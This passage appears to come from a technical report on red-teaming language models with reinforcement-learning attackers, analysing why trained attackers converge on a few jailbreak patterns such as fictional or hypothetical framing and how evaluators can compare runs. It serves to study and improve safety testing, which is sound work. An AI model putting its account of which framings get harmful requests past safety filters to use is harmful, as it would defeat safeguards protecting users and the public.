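Suppose the better pattern starts at 10 percent of attacks, so its odds against the rest are 1 to 9, and its success edge is 0.13. At *b* = 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of exp(1.3), or about 3.7, and the final share is 29 percent. At *b* = 0.02, the factor is about 665 and the share is 99 percent. At *b* = 0.005, the weight in Tava's experiments, only about one attack in 22 billion would use any other pattern. At that weight, an edge of 1.1 percentage points would be enough to lift the pattern from 10 to 50 percent.

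The better pattern ends up with the same share whether the remaining 90 percent is one pattern or nine hundred, as long as every other pattern succeeds 47 percent of the time. If the penalty is small and training is long, the attacker's final mix therefore gives almost no information about how many patterns get past the filter.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that every option open to the starting model keeps a probability above zero. But an evaluator who collects a few thousand attacks is very unlikely to see an option with a probability of one in 22 billion.

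The penalty discourages repeating one exact text much more than it discourages settling on one pattern. Putting every attack on a pattern with starting share *q* incurs a penalty of *b* ln(1/*q*). For a share of 10 percent and *b* = 0.005, this is 0.012, or about 1.2 points of success rate, and in the example the attacker gains almost 12 points in return. If the attacker instead repeats one exact text of 60 tokens, and the starting attacker gives each token a probability of 0.4, the penalty is 0.005 × 60 × ln(1/0.4), or about 0.27. The text would then have to succeed about 27 points more often than the starting mix to make up for the penalty. An attacker can therefore settle on one kind of attack and still word it differently each time. Tava's late attacks looked roughly like this, with a common opening and little other overlap in wording.

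The formula applies to individual texts, and it carries over to whole patterns only if all the texts in a pattern succeed equally often. Otherwise the attacker also shifts towards the texts that succeed most often within each pattern, which can happen while the mix of patterns stays even. This may explain the run in which the strategy families became more balanced and the attacks within each family became more alike.

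### GRPO's own penalty

GRPO does not maximise exactly this objective. It divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, and its penalty pulls on the shares in a different way. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out the mix at which GRPO training would come to rest, leaving clipping aside. For large groups, every share above zero satisfies

*pᵢ* × [1 − (*sᵢ* − *s̄*) / (*bσ*)] = *qᵢ*,

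where *s̄* is the overall success rate and *σ* the standard deviation of the rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1, *σ* is the square root of *s̄*(1 − *s̄*). They give a separate equation for groups of two. Solving both for the example gives these final shares for the better pattern, which starts at 10 percent:

| KL weight *b* | Simplified model | GRPO, large groups | GRPO, groups of two |
|---|---|---|---|
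| 0.1 | 29% | 67% | 42% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 93% | 86% |
| 0.005 | practically 100% | 98% | 97% |

Groups of 16, the size Tava used, should come close to the large-group column. At the largest weight, GRPO narrows more than the simplified model, mainly because *σ* is about 0.5 here and dividing by it doubles every difference in reward. At the smaller weights, GRPO keeps more of the alternatives because their combined share shrinks roughly in proportion to *b* instead of exponentially. At *b* = 0.005, about 1.7 percent of attacks would still use other patterns, or about 26 of the 1,536 in each of Tava's iterations. An evaluator who keeps every attack could search them for the neglected patterns.

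These figures assume that the attacker can adjust each pattern's share freely and has trained until nothing changes. Vojnovic and Yun also observe that dividing by *σ* makes the effective weight of the penalty *bσ*. At an overall success rate of 95 percent, *σ* is 0.22, so the penalty counts for less than half as much as at 50 percent. The penalty therefore does less to keep the attacker near its starting mix as its success rate approaches 100 percent.

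### Sampling in proportion to reward

Kwon and colleagues built their attacker on generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which instead train it to write each text with a probability proportional to its reward. Suppose the better pattern, with a reward of 0.60, competes with nine others that each have a reward of 0.47, and all ten cover the same number of texts. The better pattern's share is then 0.60 / (0.60 + 9 × 0.47), or 12.4 percent, and each of the others gets 9.7 percent. Under this objective, every rewarded pattern keeps a share, and the starting shares don't affect the result.

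But the number of texts does matter, because a pattern that can be worded in a hundred times as many ways as another, and succeeds as often, has a hundred times the share. Changing the target can also make it favour a single pattern again. Kwon and colleagues discuss a common variant that multiplies the reward by the starting model's probability, raising each to a chosen power, and they warn that it distorts the target. Raising the reward alone to the tenth power would increase the better pattern's share in the example from 12 to 56 percent. Trained attackers may also fail to match the target at all, because GFlowNet training is often unstable.

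Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, aim for the same proportional shares within GRPO. They divide each reward by the frequency of its outcome in the group, so a rare success gets a larger reward than a common one. Using this method for attacks requires a rule for which attacks count as the same outcome. The attacker would spread its attacks across the categories the rule defines, whether or not they correspond to different errors in the filter.

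### How quickly one pattern takes over

The time course depends on the update rule. Natural policy gradient is a method that measures the size of a step by how far the output probabilities move. With no penalty and very small steps, it gives

d/d*t* ln(*pᵢ* / *pⱼ*) = *sᵢ* − *sⱼ*.

The log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two patterns' shares, therefore grow at a rate equal to the success edge. In the example they start at ln(1/9), or −2.2, and rise by 0.13 per unit of time. The better pattern's share passes one half at about *t* = 17 and 90 percent at about *t* = 34. These values of *t* are not iteration numbers, because one unit of *t* corresponds to one update with a learning rate of 1, or a hundred updates with a learning rate of 0.01.

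At time *t*, this attacker has the same mix as the simplified model with a KL weight of 1/*t*. Stopping at *t* = 10 gives the same 29 percent as *b* = 0.1, and stopping at *t* = 50 gives the same 99 percent as *b* = 0.02. A varied set of attacks may therefore mean only that training ended early. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives a stepwise version of this result. Some developers periodically reset the penalty's reference to the current model. With these resets, *k* full rounds of optimisation at weight *b* have the same effect as a single round at *b*/*k*, so a long run can cancel the protection that a large penalty gives.

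Ordinary gradient ascent is slower to promote rare patterns. For a model that picks directly among outcomes, Sinha and colleagues derive

d/d*t* ln(*pᵢ* / *pⱼ*) = *pᵢaᵢ* − *pⱼaⱼ*,

where *aᵢ* is the success rate of pattern *i* minus the current average. With only two patterns, the better one's log-odds grow about a third as fast when its share is 10 percent as when it is 50 percent.

Both equations also assume that every pattern gets tried. Suppose a pattern always succeeds, but the untrained attacker writes it only once in 100,000 attacks. Unless training on other attacks made it more common, the pattern would have about a 31 percent chance of appearing even once over 24 iterations of 1,536 attacks, so the attacker could easily miss it.

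### Patterns that succeed equally often

If two patterns have the same success rate, the exponential factors cancel and the patterns keep their starting ratio at the KL optimum. Vojnovic and Yun get the same result for GRPO. In practice, an attacker can still stop using one of the patterns.

Suppose patterns B and C each succeed half the time. At the start, B makes up 20 percent of the attacks and C makes up 10 percent, and the other 70 percent always fail. Under natural policy gradient, B stays exactly twice as common as C. Under ordinary gradient ascent, B gets a larger update because it is more common. By the time the failing attacks are down to 1 percent, B outnumbers C by about 15 to 1, even though the filter is equally weak against both.

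Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is unavoidable even with equal rewards. Their equation supports this only while some outcomes earn below-average rewards, because otherwise every advantage is zero and the shares stop changing. In one of their tests, a small grid world with four equally rewarded regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region despite an added incentive to explore.

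Chance can also eliminate a pattern. Biologists use neutral resampling to describe how a gene variant can spread without being better than its rivals, and the same model works for attacks. Suppose there are 16 attacks, eight in each of two equally successful patterns, and every round draws 16 new attacks at random from the previous round's mix. The first round might give nine of one pattern and seven of the other. The next round then draws from that mix, and nothing pushes it back to eight and eight. Eventually all 16 attacks use the same pattern, and the other cannot return.

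The probability that two attacks picked at random use different patterns falls by an average of one sixteenth per round, so it halves about every 11 rounds. Each of the two patterns is the only one left in half of all runs. More generally, a pattern's chance of being the one left equals its starting share. With ten equally common patterns, two independent runs would end with the same pattern one time in ten, even though each run would end with a single pattern.

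GRPO averages over many groups and changes each pattern's share gradually, so chance usually works more slowly, but it still affects every update. If a group of 16 contains eight attacks from each of two patterns, and each attack has a 50 percent chance of success, one pattern has more successes than the other in 80 percent of such groups. With 1,536 attacks per round, neutral resampling would take about 1,060 rounds to halve the variety. Pure chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the narrowing that Tava saw within 24 iterations, though an early accident could determine which pattern then benefits from the feedback.

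*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies a cause other than luck for an attacker settling on few patterns. Because a network cannot produce every conceivable mix of texts, it may be able to succeed every time only by repeating a few reliable outputs. If the penalty is small, the extra success outweighs the lost variety. At *b* = 0.005, a gain of four points would offset the penalty for concentrating on outputs that the starting attacker wrote only once in 3,000 attempts. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction.

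In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) say that GRPO reinforces the first high-reward solution it finds and then stops exploring. They attribute this to the direction of the KL divergence between the trained model and its target. Reversing it may not help much. According to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, weak penalties in either direction tend to favour a concentrated mix of solutions when the rewards are equal.

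### Earlier cases with a fixed discriminator

The same problem arises in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator to produce realistic data and a discriminator to tell its output from real data. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) points out that the best generator against any fixed discriminator outputs a single point, the one that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. The discriminator might accept thousands of other points, but producing them would not improve the generator's score.

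Updating the discriminator did not solve this by itself. On a toy dataset with eight clusters, the generator moved from one cluster to another as the discriminator adapted, and never covered more than one at a time. It covered all eight when each of its updates accounted for how the discriminator would respond over the next ten steps. On a dataset with 1,000 types of image, the same change raised the number of types covered from about 31 to 327 with a small discriminator, and from 628 to 817 with one twice as large.

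An attacker might similarly switch from pattern to pattern as a filter is regularly retrained. This is not inevitable, since Liu and colleagues' self-play attacker kept a balanced mix of strategies. For a fixed filter, the argument from GANs leads to the same prediction as maximising success without a penalty.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*, found the effect in text. They used reinforcement learning to train a generator to write replies that a classifier would label as human. The classifier stayed fixed during each attack phase. Each reply's reward was its score minus the average score of the replies to the same context, which is GRPO's advantage without dividing by the standard deviation. Against a single classifier, the generator settled on replies that had little to do with the conversation but passed as human in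 most contexts.

The classifier had other weaknesses besides this universal pattern. Gao and colleagues trained it on such replies over repeated rounds, and new generators still fooled it easily. On the worst set of generated replies, it picked out the human reply only 35 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. They then added a second classifier, which checks whether a reply fits its context, and varied how randomly the generator chose its words. After training on these more varied attacks, accuracy on the worst set was 85 percent. The task was to recognise human writing, so the figures don't carry over to safety filters, but in this case the search settled on one pattern while many other errors remained.

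### What entropy adds

We can track narrowing without sorting attacks into patterns by computing entropy over a model's possible outputs instead of over strategy families. The formula is the earlier one without the division by ln *K*. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses how training changes this entropy. The change depends on the covariance between an output's probability and the change in its logit, the raw score that the network turns into a probability. Under policy-gradient methods, this covariance is proportional to the covariance between probability and advantage. Entropy therefore falls when outputs that are already common also earn above-average rewards. In the paper's experiments, the covariance was positive during most of training, so entropy kept falling.

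*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* reports experiments covering eleven models and three training algorithms, with no KL penalty. Entropy *H* dropped by 73 percent in the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of training, and 76 percent of the eventual performance gain came in the same period. Performance followed the curve *c* − *a* exp(*H*), with constants *a* and *c* fitted to the data. Since exp(*H*) is the effective number of equally likely choices, performance rose at a steady rate as that number fell.

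An early gain in variety doesn't rule out a later collapse. In the example above, the better pattern is rare at first. If the other 90 percent of attacks all use one pattern, the covariance starts out negative and the entropy over patterns rises from 0.33 to 0.69 at *t* = 17, then falls, reaching 0.33 again at *t* = 34. If the 90 percent is split equally among nine patterns, entropy falls from the start. In Tava's co-trained arm, ADR rose to 1.138 at iteration 7 and ended at 0.552, but this was a single run with a changing defender, so the early rise may have had other causes.

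Later work has questioned parts of the analysis by Cui and colleagues. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) argues that the entropy estimate is distorted because it treats different states as equivalent. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes the fall in entropy mainly to tokens with positive advantages. Token entropy can also stay high after the attacker has dropped every pattern but one, because the first few words of an attack may fix its pattern while later words still vary. Tava cites the analysis by Cui and colleagues as making reward-driven narrowing plausible, but did not test the link.

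### Predictions that experiments can test

The KL weight is the easiest thing to vary, so an evaluator could train the same attacker against the same filter at several weights and compare the successful attacks. If the attacker narrows because some patterns succeed more often than others, it should keep several successful patterns at a large weight and very few at a small one. If only one pattern succeeds even at a large weight, either the filter has few weaknesses or the starting attacker hardly ever writes the other patterns that would get past it.

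The log-odds of the leading pattern are predicted to rise linearly with training time, and faster when its edge is larger. In Tava's frozen arm, the most common opening accounted for 26 percent of attacks at iteration 1 (log-odds of about −1.0), 66 percent at iteration 12 (about 0.7) and 80 to 92 percent over the last four iterations (about 1.4 to 2.4). These values are compatible with a straight line, but the support is weak because Tava identified the most common opening separately at each iteration, so it may not have been the same one throughout.

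Testing whether chance determines which pattern wins requires many runs against a filter that every pattern is designed to bypass equally often. Under neutral resampling, each pattern should win in proportion to its starting share. Ordinary gradient ascent should favour the pattern most common at the start. If one pattern has an undetected higher success rate, that pattern should tend to win even when the starting shares change.

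All these derivations rely on an update making rewarded attacks more probable. An evaluator can check this by saving a fixed set of attacks and computing the probability the attacker assigns to each before and after an update. This requires no new attacks or further queries to the filter. Tava lists this measurement as missing.

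## Repeating the attack and comparing runs

To find out whether independent attacks find the same bypass patterns, an evaluator has to repeat the search with the same filter, judge and requests, then compare the patterns each run ends with.

### A procedure for an evaluator

The evaluator should first freeze the filter, the judge and the requests, and record exactly what they are. For a filter, the record should include the weights version, any system prompt, the blocking threshold and the sampling settings. A provider may change a model without notice. To detect this, the evaluator can send the same few hundred attacks to the filter before the first run and after the last, and check whether the verdicts differ by more than repeated sampling would explain. The requests used to train the attacker should be separate from those used to measure it. In the three-run study, Tava split 520 harmful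 requests into 286 for training, 26 for tracking progress and 208 for a final test. A hash of each part, a short code that changes if the data change, made later alterations detectable.

The next step is to repeat the search with several random seeds. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), which tested attacks on AI agents, found that single-seed comparisons were often misleading and that averaging over three or four seeds reduced the variance considerably. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also reports large differences between runs. But averaging helps only when estimating an average, such as the typical success rate. To study convergence, the evaluator has to look at each run separately, because three runs that each end on a different pattern have the same average as three runs that each keep an even mix of those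 patterns.

A few seeds can reveal that runs disagree but can't establish that they consistently agree. If each run had only a 37 percent chance of ending on pattern A, three runs would still all end there about one time in twenty. The same is true of ten runs with a 74 percent chance each, or twenty runs with an 86 percent chance each.

Runs that differ only in their seed share a starting model and an update rule, so they may all miss the same patterns. The comparison should therefore include at least one other kind of search, run against the filter with the same number of queries. Go-Explore, the method in *Large Empirical Case Study*, keeps an archive of the states it has reached and explores further from them, so it is probably less likely than ordinary reinforcement learning to drop a pattern just because another succeeds more often.

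The evaluator should save every attack at every checkpoint, including the failures, together with the request and both verdicts, because rerunning with the same seed may not reproduce them. In Tava's tracing study, the frozen and co-trained arms had the same seed and identical settings through iteration 2, but by then their ADRs were already 1.07 and 0.92. Results also fluctuate between checkpoints. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* gave both attackers the same prompts and sampled attacks from the last ten iterations, which makes the comparison less dependent on one unusual checkpoint.

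With the attacks saved, the evaluator can measure variety within each run and then compare the runs with one another. If *pₖ* and *qₖ* are the shares of family *k* among the successes of two runs, a simple measure of agreement is

overlap = Σ min(*pₖ*, *qₖ*).

The overlap between two runs is 1 when their mixes of bypass families are identical and 0 when they have no family in common. Small samples tend to overlap less than the mixes they come from. To measure this effect, we can split one run's successes at random into two halves and compute the overlap between them.

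Embeddings allow a similar comparison without labels. Suppose that within each run, the average distance between attacks on the same request falls from 0.22 to 0.14. If the distance between attacks from different runs is also 0.14, the runs have probably converged on similar attacks. If it is still 0.22, they have converged on different ones.

The stopping rule should be set before the first run and should not depend on the measure of variety. A fixed number of queries is the simplest choice. The rule should also specify which checkpoint to report and how to treat failed runs. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports the best checkpoint for each target, which suits a study of attack strength, but the attacks from that checkpoint may be more or less varied than those from the last one. Some of the paper's runs collapsed into very poor attackers when a reward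 for diversity was added. Leaving out such runs would make a search look more consistent than it is. Tava's rule stopped a run if, for example, more than 20 percent of its attacks were invalid in three consecutive attempts. A stopped run counted as a failure and was not replaced, though none of the three runs triggered the rule.

### The first case with a language model

Early work on training one language model to attack another already showed narrowing. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) attacked a chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. A written prompt shaped the chatbot's behaviour, without the refusal training used in today's models. The attacker, also based on Gopher, wrote opening questions, and a classifier estimated the probability *r* that the chatbot's reply was offensive. The attacker's reward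 was −log(1 − *r*), and the chatbot and classifier stayed fixed.

Training minimised a weighted sum of a KL penalty (weight α) and the reinforcement-learning loss (weight 1 − α). The table compares the untrained attacker, the trained attackers at three values of α, and questions that paid people wrote to provoke other chatbots. Self-BLEU measures how much of a question's wording recurs in the other questions, so a higher value means more repetition.

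| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Three-word sequences that are unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Trained, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Trained, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Trained, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| People | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

At the weakest penalty, 78 percent of the questions contained the word "invisible". The three values of α correspond to KL weights *b* = α/(1 − α) of 0.67, 0.54 and 0.43 in the earlier formula, though the reward is on a different scale. Variety fell steeply as the weight dropped by about a third, as the KL calculation predicts. But Perez and colleagues report only one attacker for each weight, so their results do not show whether an attacker trained with another seed would have settled on the same word.

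The trained attacker relied mostly on one pattern, even though its untrained version had already found several others that worked on the same chatbot. The untrained attacker had written half a million questions, and 18,444 of them drew offensive replies. Perez and colleagues grouped these questions into 100 clusters by their embeddings. They chose the number of clusters themselves, so it doesn't show how many kinds of error the chatbot made, but the published examples range from questions about acting without consequences, for example by becoming invisible, to questions about embarrassing moments.

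*No Offense Taken* (2023) repeated the experiment with a much smaller attacker and two different starting models. The first, a fine-tuned model, drew offensive replies 3.7 percent of the time, and reinforcement learning raised this only to 4.2 percent. Its self-BLEU fell from 45.0 to 38.8, so it became less repetitive. The second went from 42.1 to 68.9 percent, while its self-BLEU rose from 51.0 to 59.5. The same method therefore produced very different results because the starting models differed, and variety fell only in the run where the success rate rose substantially.

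### AdvGRPO and its collapse onto fiction

In June 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft reported a similar collapse with stronger models. Their method, AdvGRPO, trains attackers using GRPO with several rewards. They trained 7- and 14-billion-parameter attackers and a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model against a fixed GPT-4.1, which also served as the judge during training. A separate classifier scored the final tests.

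For the main reward, the judge rates the target's answer from 0 to 10 on how well it fits the request (*a*), how harmful it is (*c*) and how detailed it is (*d*). The reward is *a*(*c* + *d*)/200, so it is zero when *a* is 0, however harmful the answer is. A second reward, with half the weight, scores how faithful the attack is to the request, how well it follows the strategy in the attacker's instructions and how coherently it reads. AdvGRPO standardises each reward within its group before adding them, because otherwise a reward that varies little would hardly affect training.

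Training began with single-message attacks. The resulting attacker then learned to hold short conversations in which it could respond to the target's replies. On held-out requests from AdvBench, the success rates against GPT-4.1 were as follows:

| Attacker | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, single message | 15.8% | 72.5% |
| 7 billion, conversation | 27.5% | 90.0% |
| 14 billion, single message | 23.3% | 79.1% |
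| 14 billion, conversation | 59.1% | 90.0% |
| 9 billion, reasoning, single message | 0.0% | 79.1% |

The best attackers also succeeded against models they had not trained on.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether they could keep the attacks varied by controlling entropy. They trained three copies of the 14-billion-parameter attacker for 200 steps, changing only the entropy control. The first copy had none. The second received a bonus for less predictable choices in its first five tokens, which usually set the attack's framing. The third used on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), which rescales the updates to individual tokens so that entropy stays roughly level. Each attacker then wrote eight attacks per test request.

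The bonus raised final token entropy as intended, from 1.02 without any control to 1.60. It also raised the average cosine distance between attacks on the same request from 0.30 to 0.34, but lowered the success rate from 83.9 to 73.4 percent. A slightly larger bonus made entropy grow uncontrollably, and the attacks became incoherent. OPEFO gave a token entropy of 1.17 and left the success rate and the distance practically unchanged.

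In the samples the researchers read, attackers with OPEFO and attackers with no control almost always presented the request as material for a thriller or crime novel. Attackers with the bonus also used documentaries, training courses and professional personas. Bullwinkel's group still called this surface variation, because every attack placed the request in a harmless fictional or professional scenario. Under Tava's seven families, some of these attacks would probably be classed separately as hypothetical framing, contextual manipulation and role play. The bonus lowered success by ten points however the attacks are classified, but whether it failed to restore variety depends partly on the classification used.

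*PIPETTE* (2026) supports the stricter reading. It studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Its attackers trained against a frozen model and could earn diversity rewards by rewording a few strategies. Their estimated coverage of attacks from outside the training run stopped growing during training.

Some of the sameness in the AdvGRPO attacks may come from the attackers' instructions, which described a strategy and which they were rewarded for following. The KL weight is another reason to suspect this, because at 0.1 it was twenty times Tava's. With that weight and an overall success rate of 84 percent, the earlier GRPO calculation for large groups implies that a pattern starting at 10 percent of attacks would need a success edge of about 65 points to reach 95 percent. This is only a rough guide, because the AdvGRPO reward is more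 complicated than a single success signal, but it suggests that fiction either had a very large edge or was common from the start. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose training with several sets of instructions as a remedy, but they did not try it.

Not every trained attacker narrows its range of attacks this much. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, the untrained model's successful attacks were on average only slightly more diverse than those from the best trained models.

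### Three runs of the same attack

Tava's study of three seeds gives the fullest account of repeated runs. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the judge was the HarmBench classifier, and the defender was Phi-4-mini-instruct, a small open model from Microsoft. The defender was co-trained with the attacker. After every two attacker updates, it was trained to prefer a short refusal to the harmful answers that recent attacks had drawn. To keep this training from affecting the success figures, Tava measured progress with separate sets of attacks on the original, frozen defender.

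Each run consisted of 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates and produced 36,864 training attacks, for a total of 110,592 across the three runs. In the table, first-attempt success is the share of the 26 development requests on which the first attack succeeded, measured before training and after the last update. The final ADR values come from separate sets of attacks written at the end.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
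|---|---|---|---|
| Training attacks that succeeded | 33.5% | 17.3% | 25.2% |
| First-attempt success | 4% → 73% | 0% → 58% | 0% → 81% |
| Early ADR (after update) | 1.41 (1) | 1.66 (2) | 1.01 (1) |
| ADR at the final check | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| The same, matched for length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Variety rose before it fell in two of the runs. In Run 1, it stayed above its starting level for eight updates. In Run 2, it was up 66 percent after two updates, so an evaluator who stopped there would have reported a gain. The fall was also uneven. In Run 1, ADR was down to 0.66 after 16 updates, climbed back to 0.83 over the next two and then declined once more. Near copies rose from less than 5 percent of the attacks to between 13 and 21 percent by the end, so most attacks were still not near copies.

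Matching for length gives a smaller decline, of 28 to 32 percent instead of 37 to 39 percent. All three matched intervals lie below 1 but extend above 0.75, so no run would have passed Tava's test for narrowing if the test had used the matched figure.

Tava decided to stop training, partly for budget reasons, after seeing that the whole interval for ADR lay below 0.75 in every run at update 22. Stopping when a fluctuating measure is low tends to exaggerate the decline. The final checks came after this decision, but they used the same attackers and shared between 47 and 74 percent of their texts with the preceding checkpoint. The upper ends of the final intervals were only 0.05 to 0.07 below 0.75, about as much as ADR typically changed from one update to the next.

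The stop therefore leaves some doubt about whether each run truly passed the 0.75 test, but it is very unlikely to explain a fall from 1 to about 0.62. A fourth run, the co-trained arm of Tava's tracing study, supports this. It used the same models and schedule with a different seed, and its ADR was 0.55 after 24 updates.

### Similar narrowing, different endings

As training went on, the three runs became more alike in how much they had narrowed. The standard deviation of their ADRs was 0.30 over the first two updates and 0.03 over the last four. Their strategies did not come together in the same way. These were the shares of successful training attacks at update 24:

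| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical framing | 79% | 63% | 32% |
| Format transformation | 9% | 25% | 19% |
| All other families | 12% | 12% | 49% |
| Effective number of families | about 1.6 | about 2.1 | about 3.9 |

In Run 3, contextual manipulation accounted for 30 percent of successes and instruction override for 17 percent, so the attacker still relied on four families. Run 3 must be the run described earlier that ended with a concentration index of 0.277, because that index is too low for a run in which one family makes up more than 53 percent of attacks.

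Tava's published shares put limits on how much the strategies overlapped between runs. At the first update, format transformation was the most common strategy in all three runs, with 54, 70 and 59 percent of successes. The overlap between Runs 1 and 3 fell from at least 66 percent at that update to at most 53 percent at update 24. Between Runs 2 and 3, it fell from at least 70 percent to at most 63 percent. The strategies in these two pairs of runs therefore became less similar even as their ADRs converged. The early shares are based on only a few dozen successes per run, but sampling error tends to lower the measured overlap, so it probably doesn't explain the decline. The published shares are not enough to determine whether the overlap between Runs 1 and 2 rose or fell.

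Hypothetical framing was the most common family at the end of all three runs, and it had led without interruption since update 7 in Run 1, update 17 in Run 2 and update 18 in Run 3. Run 2 had the fewest successful attacks but still relied on hypothetical framing twice as much as Run 3, so the difference can't be only that some runs were further along. Run 3 might still have come to resemble the others with more training.

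A small early difference in how well hypothetical framing worked may have affected how varied the runs stayed. In the later reanalysis, Tava found that over the first three updates, hypothetical framing made up 6.9, 6.9 and 8.2 percent of all attacks in the three runs, but 18.4, 14.5 and 10.5 percent of the successes. It was thus about 2.7, 2.1 and 1.3 times as successful as the average attack. The run with the smallest early advantage stayed most varied, although three runs would fall into this order by chance one time in six.

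The main weakness of this comparison, for the question about a fixed filter, is that the defender was co-trained with the attacker. All three runs started against the same defender, but by update 24 each faced a different version, trained on that run's attacks. The strategies may have diverged because the defenders had learned to refuse different things. Tava's tracing study had only one arm with a frozen defender. In that arm, the leading family alternated between hypothetical framing and format transformation, whereas hypothetical framing reached 57 to 62 percent in the co-trained arm. Running several seeds against one frozen defender would be a much better test. For now, the evidence that attackers narrow by a similar amount is considerably stronger than the evidence that they end on the same patterns.

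### Why even the agreement is weak evidence

Hypothetical framing led for all three attackers, but this is weaker evidence about the filter than it seems because they started from the same model. In the neutral resampling described earlier, a pattern's chance of being the only one left equals its starting share. Suppose a filter has ten equally successful bypass patterns, and the starting model writes one of them 70 percent of the time and the other nine equally often in the remaining 30 percent. Two runs would then end on the same pattern half the time (0.7² + 9 × 0.033² ≈ 0.50), compared with one time in ten for the same filter if all the patterns started out equally common.

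Starting shares cannot fully explain Tava's runs, since hypothetical framing was rare at first. But attackers also inherit skills from their starting model. A model trained on a lot of fiction may write stories more convincingly than personas, so stories will succeed more often even if the filter is equally weak against both. Every attacker built on that model would share this advantage.

The shared requests have a similar effect. Each run drew its own panel of 96 training requests from the same 286, so two independent panels would have about 32 requests in common. Tava then measured all three attackers on the same 26 development requests. AdvBench consists of requests for specific kinds of harmful content, and some framings may work better than others on these. A filter might have quite different weaknesses on requests about, say, personal advice or long technical projects.

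The same caution applies to the agreement between Tava's results and those of Bullwinkel and colleagues. Fictional framings became dominant in both experiments, although one attacked GPT-4.1 and the other a much smaller model. But the attackers in which Bullwinkel's group studied this collapse were, like Tava's, built on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and trained on AdvBench. Changing the starting model and the list of requests, separately and then together, would show how much the agreement depends on these shared choices.

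### Comparing different searches and human attackers

None of these experiments used a single rule to classify the successful attacks that different search methods, or people, found against one fixed filter. Perez and colleagues came closest by putting questions from several methods and from people to the same chatbot. They also identified the 100 noun phrases in the model-written questions that most often led to offensive replies, and 35 of those phrases did not appear in the human messages. About 36 percent of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19 percent of those from the attackers trained by reinforcement learning.

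These differences suggest that people and programs find partly different weaknesses. But the people wrote their questions for other chatbots and could not adapt them to this one. Even when a person and a program used the same phrase, they may not have exploited the same error. Perez's group clustered only the untrained attacker's successes, so their results do not show how many of those clusters the human questions would have fallen into.

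Bullwinkel and colleagues tested several attackers on GPT-4.1 with the same requests and the same final judge, but compared only their success rates. SEMA, an attacker that writes all its messages in advance, succeeded on 92.5 percent of the AdvBench requests, and the researchers' own conversational attacker succeeded on 90.0 percent. Both were built on the same 14-billion-parameter model. The two attackers may have used the same few framings or entirely different ones, and labelling the existing attacks by framing would be an easy way to find out.

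## Finding out whether the search, the judge or the filter causes the narrowing

An attacker's outputs can become more alike because the attacker concentrates on whatever succeeds most often, because the judge favours one kind of answer, or because a defender that learns blocks everything else. An evaluator can't tell which of these is happening from the fall in variety alone. To separate them, the evaluator can write down what they would expect to see under each cause, then change only one part of the training loop and see which predictions fail.

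Tava used this method in the tracing study of November 2026, which compares six candidate causes.

### Six candidates and three arms

| Candidate cause | What should happen if it is the main cause |
|---|---|
| Defender adaptation | Attacks narrow less, or not at all, against a frozen defender |
| Success edge | Some attacks succeed more often even if the defender never changes |
| Reward reinforcement | Successful attacks are less varied than the rest, and the next batch resembles them |
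| Row cap | The attacks selected for training differ from those that were eligible |
| Update size | Narrowing follows a few very large updates, and smaller steps prevent it |
| Measurement | ADR falls because the texts get longer, while the variety of strategies holds |

The row cap limits how many attacks an update can use. In most iterations, 1,170 to 1,490 of the 1,536 attacks had a nonzero advantage, and Tava trained on a random sample of at most 512. A sample could overrepresent one kind of attack by chance.

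The success edge can determine which pattern gains, and reward reinforcement can then make that pattern more common in the next batch.

All three arms had the same seed, requests, judge and untrained models. One arm had a frozen defender and the other two had co-trained defenders. Tava halved the attacker's learning rate in one of the co-trained arms. These arms directly test two candidate causes, defender adaptation and update size. For the other four causes, Tava relied on records from inside the loop, which are weaker evidence because many things change together during training.

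Before the first iteration, Tava chose two main measurements: the change in ADR over 12 iterations and the slope of ADR from iteration 3 to iteration 12. The decision to continue to iteration 24 came after those results, so the later figures are exploratory. The measurements from inside the loop are also exploratory.

### Narrowing without an adapting defender

| | Frozen defender | Co-trained defender | Half learning rate |
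|---|---|---|---|
| ADR at iteration 12 | 0.496 | 0.891 | 0.995 |
| ADR at iteration 24 | 0.519 | 0.552 | 0.705 |
| First iteration with ADR below 0.75 | 10 | 16 | 19 |
| Attacks that succeed against the original defender, iteration 24 | 67% | 84% | 53% |

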